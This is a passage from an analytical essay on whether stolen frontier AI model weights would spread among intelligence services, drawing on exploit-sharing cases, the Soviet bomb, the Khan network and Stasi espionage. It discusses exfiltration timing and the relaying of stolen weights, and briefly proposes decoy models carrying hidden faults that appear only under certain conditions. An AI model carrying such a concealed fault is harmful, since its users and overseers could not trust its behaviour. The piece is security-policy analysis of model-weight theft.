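An attack method spread even faster in September 2026. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) reports that multiple state-aligned groups rapidly adopted the same set of exploits against Chrome and Windows. IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026) says four groups began using it within days of one another, although they don't otherwise share tools. Google had fixed the two Chrome flaws only on 3 and 8 September. Again, the four groups may work for fewer than four governments.

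In both cases the exploit itself spread from group to group. This makes parallel theft of a victim's files possible, but isn't itself an example of it. Parallel theft can work even if the files are large and nobody uses them where a victim could see. It is more likely to work for weights than the other ways hacking tools and other secrets have spread.

However, an email server has to be reachable from the internet, and a flaw in one might get an intelligence service only into a developer's business systems, which is as far as Cathedral's agents got at Anthropic.

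If attackers had been exploiting Exchange since early January, they had about two months before the patches came out. That is ample time to copy a 2-terabyte model over a fast connection. But if the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 kilobytes per second, attackers could copy only about 52 gigabytes in that time, less than 3 percent of the file.

Patching a security flaw can't undo a theft of the weights, but it can stop other intelligence services from exploiting the same flaw. The number of services that stole the weights would therefore depend partly on how quickly the developer found the flaw. If one service broke in without leaving a trace, the flaw could stay open for the next.

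### Second-hand theft

Turla, a hacking group that the US cybersecurity agency attributes to Russia's Federal Security Service, has repeatedly stolen from other hackers. In a joint advisory with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the NSA (2019) traced two of Turla's tools to Iran. Turla had broken into servers that Iranian hackers used for their operations. It took lists of their victims, credentials for their systems and the code needed to build new versions of at least one of their tools.

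Turla first tried the Iranian tools on networks it had already broken into, then used them on new victims. It also scanned addresses in at least 35 countries for backdoors that the Iranians might have left, so it evidently didn't know where they all were. According to the advisory, the Iranians almost certainly did not know that the Russians were using their tools.

Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) describes a case closer to the theft of weights that have already been stolen. From November 2022, Turla broke into servers that a Pakistan-based espionage group used to control its operations and store stolen files. In Afghanistan, Turla used this access to plant its own backdoors in government computers. In India, it mostly left the victims' computers alone and put its software on the group's servers, some of which held data from Indian military and defence institutions. Russia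 could therefore collect Indian military documents from the group's copies without breaking into India's networks.

Microsoft counted at least six other groups whose tools or servers Turla had used over seven years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists some earlier cases, including a 2022 attempt to use the backdoor of a group based in Kazakhstan. Microsoft calls the practice unusual but not unique. Western agencies may well do it too. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) cites documents released by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, and reports that the British signals agency GCHQ declined to comment on Western operations.

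Hacking tools may also spread through sales. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows an iPhone hacking kit with 23 exploits through three users in 2025. In February a surveillance company's customer was using it against selected targets. By the summer suspected Russian spies had planted it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google couldn't establish how the kit had moved between them, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

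Coruna probably began as an American tool. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a founder of the security firm iVerify, who thought Coruna had the hallmarks of other code publicly attributed to the US government. It also cites TechCrunch's interviews with two former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris, who said the company's Trenchant division developed at least part of the kit.

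An old kit can remain useful for a long time. Apple had already patched all the flaws Coruna exploited when Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Yet *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) found criminals spreading kits from the Coruna family and another family through online advertisements between May and November 2026. The advertisements targeted people in more than 47 countries, and just opening the page behind one could infect an iPhone that its owner hadn't updated.

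Weights could pass from a strong service to a weak one through a market like this, much as buyers have obtained stolen nuclear designs. Selling weights would be riskier than selling an exploit, because the buyer could make further copies and the seller could never disable them.

Stolen weights would be most exposed to being stolen again in the first hours or days. A thief hiding its identity would probably send the file through rented servers in other countries, and Turla was inside this kind of server when it reached the data the Pakistani group had stolen. A careful thief would encrypt the weights before moving them, so that anyone who found the file couldn't use it. Once the weights were on an isolated network in the thief's own country, they could be as hard to steal as they would be from a well-defended developer.

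Turla belongs to one of the most capable services in the world and has stolen from those of Iran and Pakistan, which are at least a step below. But a stolen frontier model would usually have to spread from stronger services to weaker ones, because the strongest would get it first and the others would have to take it from them. The Shadow Brokers got tools that the NSA wanted to keep, so a top-tier service can lose its secrets. However, nobody has publicly established how they did it, so it is hard to judge how many others could do the same.

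### Would a thief keep its copy to itself?

Hacking tools are a partial test of the view that a service would hoard stolen weights, because services have tried to keep secret both their own tools and their access to other people's.

| Who kept the secret | What it was | Roughly how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | EpMe | 2013 or earlier to March 2017 | Lockheed Martin caught APT31's version |
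| APT31 | Jian, its version of EpMe | October 2014 to March 2017 | Lockheed Martin caught it in use |
| Buckeye | Its exploit for delivering DoublePulsar | March 2016 to September 2018 | Symantec found the zero-day and told Microsoft |
| Turla | Access to Iranian hackers' tools | 2017 to 2019 | Investigators compared victims and servers |
| Turla | Access to the Pakistani group's servers | November 2022 to December 2024 | Microsoft and the telecoms company Lumen traced the traffic |

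None of these groups is known to have given its hacking tools to another state. Buckeye wrapped DoublePulsar in extra layers of code, which Lechtik and Grossman interpret as an attempt to hide its American origin. However, Symantec saw Buckeye's exploit in use after the group's other tools had disappeared in 2017, and suggests that Buckeye may have passed it to an associated group. This and the Exchange attacks suggest that states share hacking tools among their own groups but not with other states. A stolen model might therefore reach a dozen Chinese agencies and contractors without reaching Russia.

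But keeping the tools secret didn't stop other parties from getting them. Before April 2017, at least three parties had EpMe: the NSA, APT31 and the Shadow Brokers. At least three also had some version of DoublePulsar: the NSA, Buckeye and the Shadow Brokers. Schneier asked whether China and Russia had each stolen the tools from the NSA or one had stolen them from the other, and he doubted that anyone knew.

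The secrets in the table lasted between about two and four years, which would be a long time for a model. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best freely downloadable ones. If that is right, stolen weights would no longer give a thief much of an edge after two years. They might still spread then, but other services could already download a model at least as good. Slow spread therefore gives little more support than no spread to the claim that every service would get a powerful model.

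These periods may overstate how long the secrets lasted, though. They run until a company or government outside the operation found out, and a rival service may have known much earlier without telling anyone. The NSA's secret lasted until March 2017 by this measure, but APT31 had the files by 2014.

In the other direction, the table is bound to make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it includes only those that eventually came out. Nobody can count the stolen tools that a single service still holds in secret. Researchers can miss even a published tool. The files that the Shadow Brokers released included EpMo, an exploit related to EpMe, and were on a public website for four years before Itkin and Cohen described EpMo.

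Every secret in the table came out because somebody noticed a tool at work on a victim's computer or a connection between two groups' servers. An intelligence service that ran stolen weights inside its own building would avoid most of this exposure. It could use the model to find software flaws or sort through intercepted messages, and its targets would see at most the results. A careful thief could therefore probably keep weights secret for longer than an exploit.

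The public could be the last to learn that a model had been stolen. APT31 had copied EpMe by October 2014, but Itkin and Cohen did not reveal the theft until February 2021. They were able to compare APT31's copy with the original because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. If a stolen model were kept in a foreign data centre, outsiders would have nothing to compare, and a theft in 2026 could easily stay unknown into the 2030s.

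Hoarding also gets harder as the number of holders grows, because one careless or spiteful holder is enough to make the weights public. If each holder independently had a 10 percent chance of letting the weights out in a given year, they would stay secret that year 90 percent of the time with one holder, but only 53 percent of the time with six. The argument from hoarding is therefore strongest when only one or two services can break into the developer.

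## Stolen nuclear designs: the Soviet bomb and the Khan network

None of the hacking groups in the previous section is known to have given stolen tools to another state, but stolen nuclear technology has passed from one state to others. The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb from stolen American plans, and Pakistan enriched uranium with machines based on stolen European plans. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who took the European plans to Pakistan, then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

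But the thieves needed years to turn the documents into something that worked. Several scholars generalize from this, arguing that a stolen design is worth little without skills that nobody can write down. If that were also true of model weights, a theft would matter much less than claimed.

### What Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, went to Los Alamos, New Mexico, with a British team that helped design the first atomic bombs. He worked on the plutonium bomb's core and its initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction. In June 1945, he handed a package to a Soviet courier in Santa Fe. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, Fuchs supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States would test on 16 July and drop on Nagasaki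 on 9 August. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the same bomb and of several ways to purify plutonium.

The bomb worked by implosion. A ball of plutonium, not dense enough to explode by itself, sat inside a shell of ordinary explosives. The explosives were shaped to focus their blast inwards and squeeze the ball until a chain reaction could run through it. They all had to go off at almost exactly the same moment.

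Until July 1944, the Americans worked on a simpler plutonium bomb alongside this design. It would have fired one piece of the metal into another like a gun. They abandoned the plan when they found that plutonium from a reactor would start reacting too early and fizzle. Anyone with Fuchs's papers could avoid that mistake.

According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers in the second half of 1945. The team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. The Soviet Union exploded the copy in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, with a force of about 22 kilotons of TNT. Those involved said it differed only slightly from the American original.

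According to the Nuclear Museum, American codebreakers identified Fuchs from decrypted Soviet cables only in 1949, four years after he passed on the bomb design. He was arrested early in 1950.

### How much time the theft saved

Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought that spies had saved the project one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Nuclear Museum cites experts who also estimate one to two years, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. A book review published by the CIA gives spying more credit, calling the 1949 test the direct result of Soviet infiltration of the American project.

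These views can be reconciled. Espionage produced the 1949 test, since the bomb was an American design. Without espionage, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb of its own design in 1950 or 1951.

The witnesses had reputations to protect, though. When former Soviet intelligence officers took credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the scientists were angry and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said they still had to answer many questions themselves. Flerov was on the scientists' side, so the "at most" estimate may be a little low.

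History Today considers such a time saving insignificant compared with decades of nuclear confrontation. A year would matter far more in AI, where the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the free ones.

Espionage couldn't supply uranium, reactors to turn it into plutonium, plants to purify the plutonium, or enough trained people. When Khariton requested 70 people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but the work eventually took many times that number. The scientists struggled to cast large, even blocks of explosive and to set them off simultaneously. They knew little about mass production, and in 1948 the government brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to run that side of the work.

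According to Khariton, Fuchs's information did little to reduce the number of experiments. The Soviet team repeated the American calculations and measurements. The information mainly gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

### A bomber copied from a bomber

While Khariton's team worked from papers, Soviet aircraft engineers were copying a physical aircraft, the American B-29 bomber. Several B-29s made emergency landings on Soviet territory in 1944, and the Soviet government kept them. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau used them as the pattern for the Tu-4, which first flew on 19 May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories built 847.

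Engineers with a B-29 in the hangar could remove and measure any part they didn't understand, which Fuchs's diagram didn't allow. But Soviet industry still had to manufacture a version of every part, and it used its own engine rather than copying the B-29's. That engine was descended from an American one built under licence in the 1930s. Copying the plane was possible partly because the Soviet Union already had an aircraft industry with long experience of American designs.

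The work also prepared Tupolev's bureau to design later bombers. The Tu-85, which first flew in January 1951, descended from the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29. It was more than 50 percent heavier than the Tu-4 and had nearly double its range. The Soviet Union cancelled the Tu-85 for a newer bomber, but by then its engineers had moved beyond the B-29's design.

### From a Dutch laboratory to Libya

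A uranium bomb needs uranium rich in uranium-235, a form that makes up less than 1 percent of the natural metal. A centrifuge separates it by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them.

In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for FDO, a research laboratory that helped develop centrifuges for URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, saw sensitive documents in Khan's home and warned that Khan was a spy. Nobody acted on the warning, and Veerman lost his job. Khan passed the information to Pakistan, which wanted to respond to India's 1974 nuclear test.

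Pakistan founded an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta in 1976. It bought parts from foreign companies, and its progress soon worried other governments. The United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Khan later claimed that Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982, about six years after the laboratory was founded. It helped that Khan, who stole the drawings, had worked in the industry and could explain what they meant.

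US officials say that China gave Pakistan a design for the bomb itself, a warhead successfully tested in 1966. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to master the implosion system.

China's gift to Pakistan shows that states sometimes share their most dangerous technology with an ally that faces a common rival. Both countries had reason to fear India. This weakens the argument that a state would keep a powerful stolen model to itself. States can also change their minds about sharing. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb in 1957, then broke the promise and withdrew its experts in 1960.

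Khan began selling in the 1980s. Pakistan was moving to a better centrifuge, which left a surplus of older machines and parts, and Khan had been ordering far more components than Pakistan needed.

| Customer | When | What the network supplied | Known price | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987, then 1993 to about 1999 | Designs, later centrifuges and parts | About $3 million for the first designs | The basis of the enrichment plant at Natanz |
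| North Korea | Probably the 1990s | Centrifuge technology | None known | An enrichment programme; its first test, in 2006, is thought to have used plutonium |
| Libya | Mid-1990s to 2003 | Sample centrifuges, parts and a weapon design | Reportedly $100 million for a complete programme | Libya gave it up |

Iran bought centrifuge designs in its first deal with the Khan network, made in a Dubai hotel room. According to openDemocracy, Iran then tried to use the designs to buy parts and build its own centrifuges, but struggled, and in 1993 it came back for actual machines.

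Libya tried to buy everything it needed from the Khan network. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports an order for 10,000 of the more advanced centrifuges, each with roughly 100 different components, or about a million components in total. Workshops in several countries made parts for the network, including rotors in Malaysia. One of the two advanced machines that Libya received as samples lacked the coating needed to protect it from the corrosive gas. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the equipment to build weapons, and notes that the country often bought advanced arms its forces couldn't operate.

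In October 2003, the United States and its partners intercepted the BBC China, a German ship carrying centrifuge parts that Libya had ordered from the network. In December, after secret talks, the British and US governments announced that Libya would abandon its weapons programmes. Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* credits the disarmament that followed with exposing the network publicly, 16 years after the sale in Dubai. Pakistan placed Khan under house arrest in 2004, but Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reports a later study that found parts of the network still active. By then, Iran had built its own supply network, which was at least as large.

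The argument that a state would hoard stolen weights depends on the state acting as a single careful owner. Pakistan had to rely on A. Q. Khan, who had foreign suppliers, surplus stock and a popular reputation as the "father of the bomb" (Carnegie Council, *Shopping for Bombs*, 2006). How much Pakistan's leaders knew about his sales remains disputed. Either they approved the sales and so weren't hoarding, or they had lost control of the technology.

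A stolen model could spread in similar ways. Dozens of engineers at the intelligence service that stole it might be able to copy the file, and one of them could sell it without a workshop like the one Khan's network used in Malaysia. The service might also see little harm in trading last year's model once it had this year's, much as Khan sold older centrifuges.

Khan's theft also shows that the use of a technology depends heavily on its owner. URENCO's centrifuges made fuel for power stations. Its Dutch and German partners had the technology throughout and never built a bomb, while Pakistan used the same technology to build one. A state's treaties, alliances and enemies affected the result more than its technical ability. No comparable treaty forbids a state to use an AI model for hacking, so having the weights would predict military use better than having centrifuges did.

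### Skills that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could teach by letter. Explicit knowledge, such as a blueprint or a computer file, can travel without the person who produced it.

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives the example of Iran, which had the information and materials to make centrifuges but found that many of them tore themselves apart. Its engineers eventually discovered that technicians had assembled the machines with bare hands. Traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor that turned 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. However, the missing knowledge was an instruction to wear gloves, which is easy to write down, and Iran worked it out itself, probably in weeks.

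MacKenzie and Spinardi made the wider argument in 1995, drawing on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who insisted that even the best computer simulations couldn't replace a designer's judgement. The history of Los Alamos supported the argument. The first plan, in 1942, provided for 43 people, because the physicists assumed that making a bomb would be easy once they had the material. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

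Every later nuclear programme that MacKenzie and Spinardi could date seems to have taken longer than the American original, even when it began with someone else's design. But on the same evidence, every country's first test seems to have worked, which they acknowledge is surprising if hard-won experience is so important.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to what Los Alamos had written down, but its first two bombs fizzled. One left its test tower standing. Livermore had chosen a new material instead of copying a proven bomb, so the fizzles may mostly show that new designs are risky.

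Britain is a better test because more than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the written records stayed in the United States when it ended the collaboration in 1946. In 1947 Britain began trying to copy the American bomb from the team's memories. This took five years, slightly longer than the Soviet Union had needed with stolen papers but no Los Alamos veterans. If skill had been the main obstacle, the British should have been much quicker.

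The British team had other handicaps. No member had worked on every part of the bomb, several government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend than the superpowers. But both countries had to build an industry to make plutonium, which probably explains more of the delay than a lack of tacit knowledge does. Dennis concludes that lacking such knowledge doesn't stop a weapons programme but makes it slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on.

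### Why stolen fighter plans went only so far

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) extend the objection to modern weapons. They argue that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy than they were a century ago, despite the internet and cyber-espionage. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. These components have to work together, and the experience of getting them to do so is spread across thousands of employees, so a spy who recruits one engineer gets only a fraction of it.

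Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers, Imperial Germany and China. Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced battleship of its day, within about five years, using skills from its steel and chemical industries. China had far more stolen information to work from when it tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22, with weaker engines and a shape that radar can detect more easily from the side and rear. China spent some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft and was still having trouble with it.

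The theft doesn't seem to have saved much money either. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22. That would be a saving of 16 to 30 percent per plane, although they put it at 14 to 20 percent.

The comparison has two weaknesses. China began work on its J-20 fighter in the late 1990s and was testing it by 2010, so some of the stolen data came too late to shape the design. The evidence also ends in early 2019, when the J-20 was barely in service, so it shows that copying was slow but not that it failed.

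The American cases are more persuasive because they involve no foreign thief. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011 and estimated six years later that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, even though it owned every drawing. It also needed about ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, after almost all the staff who understood the process had left.

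Sometimes a state that steals a design lacks the tools to build it. A spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

### What carries over to model weights

Stolen weights are more like the B-29 than like Fuchs's sketch, but they are much easier to copy than either because the thief doesn't have to manufacture anything to a tolerance of a tenth of a millimetre. The hypothetical 2-terabyte model is one twenty-fifth the size of the data Chinese hackers took from the Pentagon, and it would work as well in Beijing as in San Francisco.

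The developer's staff used a great deal of tacit knowledge to train the model, such as which data to keep, which experiments to abandon and how to rescue a failing training run. The thief can use the model without knowing any of this. Dennis describes a similar change in biology, where copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but companies built the skill into a machine that any trained worker could operate. Model weights incorporate their makers' skill even more completely than that machine did.

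A stolen model is also easier to check than a stolen bomb design. An intelligence service could test the model in an afternoon by giving it problems, whereas Khariton's team couldn't be sure its design worked until the test explosion in 1949.

Precision also matters less for a stolen model than for a fighter engine. Gilli and Gilli point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. An intelligence service can tolerate a model that sometimes crashes, because its engineers can restart it.

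Running stolen weights still takes skill. The weights are useless without software that puts them together in the right order, and a thief who didn't steal that software too would have to reconstruct it. A large model also has to run across many chips at once, and software written for one company's chips may need a lot of work to run on another's. China has many people who do this work, since its companies build and serve large models, but Iran or North Korea would find fewer.

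The tacit-knowledge objection therefore partly weakens the word "every" in the claim. A delay that hardly mattered to a bomb programme could remove most of a stolen model's value. Iran bought centrifuge designs in 1987 and returned for machines six years later. If a weaker service took even nine months to get a stolen model working well, it might have little advantage over rivals who had simply downloaded a model.

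A state that steals model weights still needs computing power to run them, just as a state that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium to build it. Computing power is easier to get, because many countries already have data centres for ordinary business. An official quoted by RFE/RL thought terrorists were unlikely to seek centrifuge designs, because using them would take a state apparatus, a major industry and large numbers of scientists. Running a stolen model would take a data centre and a capable team of engineers.

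The objection is much stronger for the next model. Because the Soviet Union had to remake everything it stole, it gained reactors, factories and thousands of experienced people. It tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953, four years after its copied bomb, and Tupolev's engineers went from the Tu-4 to larger aircraft of their own. Copying a file is easy, which makes the theft attractive, but it teaches the intelligence service almost nothing. Unless its country has developers who can train the next model, the service will depend on stealing that one too.

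Unlike Fuchs's papers, a stolen model can answer questions. It could write training software, explain why an experiment had failed and suggest another. It might not reveal its developer's secret methods, but it could supply some of the general skill that a weaker team lacked. The comparison of stolen weights with duplicate atomic bombs leaves out this help with research, which a bomb can't provide. A thief would depend less on the model's developers if the model could do more AI research by itself.

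## Espionage for industry: East Germany, the Soviet Union and China

East Germany's intelligence service kept an electronic catalogue of the technology it stole from the West, and a copy survived the collapse of the state. Economists could use it to measure whether the stolen technology made the country's industry more productive, which is impossible for most espionage. This bears on the commercial half of the claim's fourth link. A service that has stolen a model must still pass the model, or what it can learn from it, to a company that can make money from it.

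Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was a third as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 29 percent as productive without the spying. The theft therefore narrowed the gap but left most of it in place.

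### How East German companies ordered secrets

From the late 1940s the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist countries. East Germany couldn't legally buy many of the machines and components it wanted, so it had the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, obtain them. A longer draft of the study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), reports that the Stasi's science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988, and that its informants in the West were mostly engineers and other salaried employees, often in the middle ranks of their companies.

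East German companies could submit wish-lists. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. The Stasi numbered the application and passed it on. In May and June 1988 an informant code-named Zelter supplied manufacturing information and a sample chip, and in September another, Joker, obtained the production technology. That same month, Carl Zeiss Jena presented its own version of the chip to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. By then Japanese companies had been selling such chips in volume for about two years, and East Germany never mass-produced its version.

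The Stasi had branch offices inside some companies, including Carl Zeiss Jena. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) reports that such offices collected suggestions from senior employees about which Western technologies and publications to target. This solved a problem intelligence services often have, since spies rarely know what engineers need.

The catalogue lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while the most productive, at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. About two-thirds of the items that the economists could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics.

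### What the theft was worth

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Glitz and Meyersson compared 16 industries in East and West Germany from 1970 to 1989. They checked whether an industry's East-West productivity gap narrowed more over three years when more stolen information, relative to the industry's size, had arrived in the years before. They allowed for lasting differences between industries, changes that affected all industries in the same year, and each side's own research, measured by patent applications.

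The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that were going to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson ran two more tests. One used only the information they would expect from informants already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could know which industries would do well later. The other used the drop in information when a productive informant stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their job. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main method. Glitz and Meyersson also looked at 18 other developed countries, which got none of the stolen information, and found no significant narrowing of their gaps with West Germany.

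These tests are fairly convincing evidence that the spying helped, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The June 2017 draft put the average gap at 189 percent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, equivalent to a fall of only two or three percent in relative productivity. Another draft from that year put the loss at 10.3 percent, and the published figure is 13.3. The estimate changed so much between versions that it must depend heavily on the choice of model.

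*Fact of the Week* (2020), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, repeats an estimate from one of the drafts that an €11 million programme returned over 500 times its cost. That cost looks too low, because €11 million spread over 260 staff is about €42,000 each, little more than a year's wages.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and it was largest in industries already close to the Western frontier, because an industry needs to be fairly advanced to use an advanced secret. Electronics was far behind, but it received so much material that the effect was still large. According to the 2017 draft, the productivity gap in electronics was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without the theft.

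Stealing also replaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information tended to apply for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, considers the whole programme a failure because it brought secrecy to science, which needs openness, and took money away from developing technology. Glitz and Meyersson accept the damage to research but count the programme as a success overall. They are probably right about the years they measured, but Macrakis may be right about what would have followed, since a country that copies for 20 years has fewer people who can develop technology of their own.

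Model weights would be an extreme case of the rare high-quality item, because one file could be worth more than everything else a service stole that year. But East Germany stole things it couldn't buy, whereas a state that steals a model gains only that model's advantage over models it could get for free.

### The Soviet shopping list

The Soviet Union had a similar system on a larger scale. In 1970 its intelligence service, the KGB, set up Directorate T to collect Western research and development (Oleson 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). The directorate's officers abroad were known as Line X. Western governments knew little about the programme until Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel in the directorate, began working for French intelligence. Vetrov, code-named Farewell, photographed some 4,000 KGB documents. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response, writes in *Duping the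 Soviets* (1996) that the French president, François Mitterrand, told Ronald Reagan about the source in the summer of 1981.

The CIA's September 1985 report, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, drew heavily on this material. Each year the ministries that built Soviet weapons sent requests for particular documents and equipment to the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production. The commission combined the requests into a single list and assigned each item to one or more collectors, including the KGB, military intelligence, the Academy of Sciences, trade officials and the intelligence services of allied countries. The ministries later reported how much time and money each item had saved.

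According to the CIA, the list contained more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors at least partly met about a third of them. More than 5,000 military research projects benefited each year. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their aviation and radar industries five years of development and 35 million roubles. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents collected each year were unclassified.

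The estimated savings are hard to trust because they came from ministries that wanted more stolen material and spies who wanted credit. The CIA also had a reason to publish them, since the Reagan administration was arguing for tighter export controls.

Defence industries received 44 percent of the 5,456 pieces of equipment and components that Directorate T acquired in 1980, according to Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin's *The Sword and the Shield* (1999). Civilian industry received 28 percent, and the KGB and other agencies received the remaining 28 percent. The book uses both KGB files and Vetrov's documents.

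Andrew and Mitrokhin also report that just over half of the intelligence Directorate T obtained that year came from allied services, above all those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Such large and regular sharing between states is rare in the record of stolen hacking tools. But it happened within an alliance under Soviet control, and most of it went to Moscow. If model weights spread in a similar way, they might reach a thief's dependent allies long before they reached its rivals.

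Civilian industry often gained little from the stolen technology it received. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that such technology often led the Soviet Union into technical dead ends. Computers are the usual example. Around 1970 the Soviet Union and its allies gave up much of their own design work and copied IBM's System/360. Copying gave them access to a large body of existing software but tied them to a machine that IBM had announced in 1964, and they stayed years behind. East Germany did better at first. By 1970 its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 machines a year.

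### Flawed chips and the pipeline story

Once the Americans had the shopping list, they could feed the Soviet Union faulty versions of the technology it wanted. Weiss writes that he proposed this to the CIA's director, William Casey, in January 1982. American companies helped prepare goods that would pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

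Malicious Life, a security company's podcast, describes a 1982 KGB scheme to buy equipment for making computer chips. US Customs intercepted the container, replaced the equipment with about 6,000 pounds of sand and sent it on.

The most famous story has much weaker evidence behind it. In *At the Abyss* (2004), Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that the CIA had planted faulty control software in a Siberian gas pipeline. According to Reed, the software made pumps and valves run at pressures the pipe couldn't take, and in the summer of 1982 the pipeline exploded with the force of three kilotons of TNT.

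No other participant has confirmed this. Weiss mentions turbines but neither software nor an explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region at the time, said the only large blast that year was in April, that it came from poor construction, and that workers repaired the damage within a day. Weiss also made his proposal only that January, which left little time. An explosion the size of a small atomic bomb should have left more evidence than one memoir. It may have happened in some smaller form, but it would be unwise to rely on the story.

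The better-supported part of the account still matters for model weights. A developer that expected a theft could leave a decoy, such as a model with a hidden fault that appears only in certain conditions. The thief's first tests could easily miss the fault, because general tests are poor at finding deliberately hidden faults. Suspicion of decoys might make an intelligence service slower to give a stolen model important work. But a thief who steals the model that the developer's customers are using can be fairly sure that it isn't a decoy.

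### Spying for the state and spying for companies

The United States doesn't deny spying on foreign companies, but says it doesn't do so to help its own. In September 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that American agencies don't steal foreign companies' trade secrets on behalf of US companies or pass them intelligence to raise their profits. A presidential directive of January 2014 made this a rule, allowing agencies to collect trade secrets for national security but forbidding them to do so for the commercial advantage of American business.

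The rule has a practical reason as well as a moral one. If the CIA stole a design for a better car engine, it would have to choose whether to give it to Ford or General Motors, and the other company would have grounds to complain. The Stasi didn't have this problem because the East German state owned the factories.

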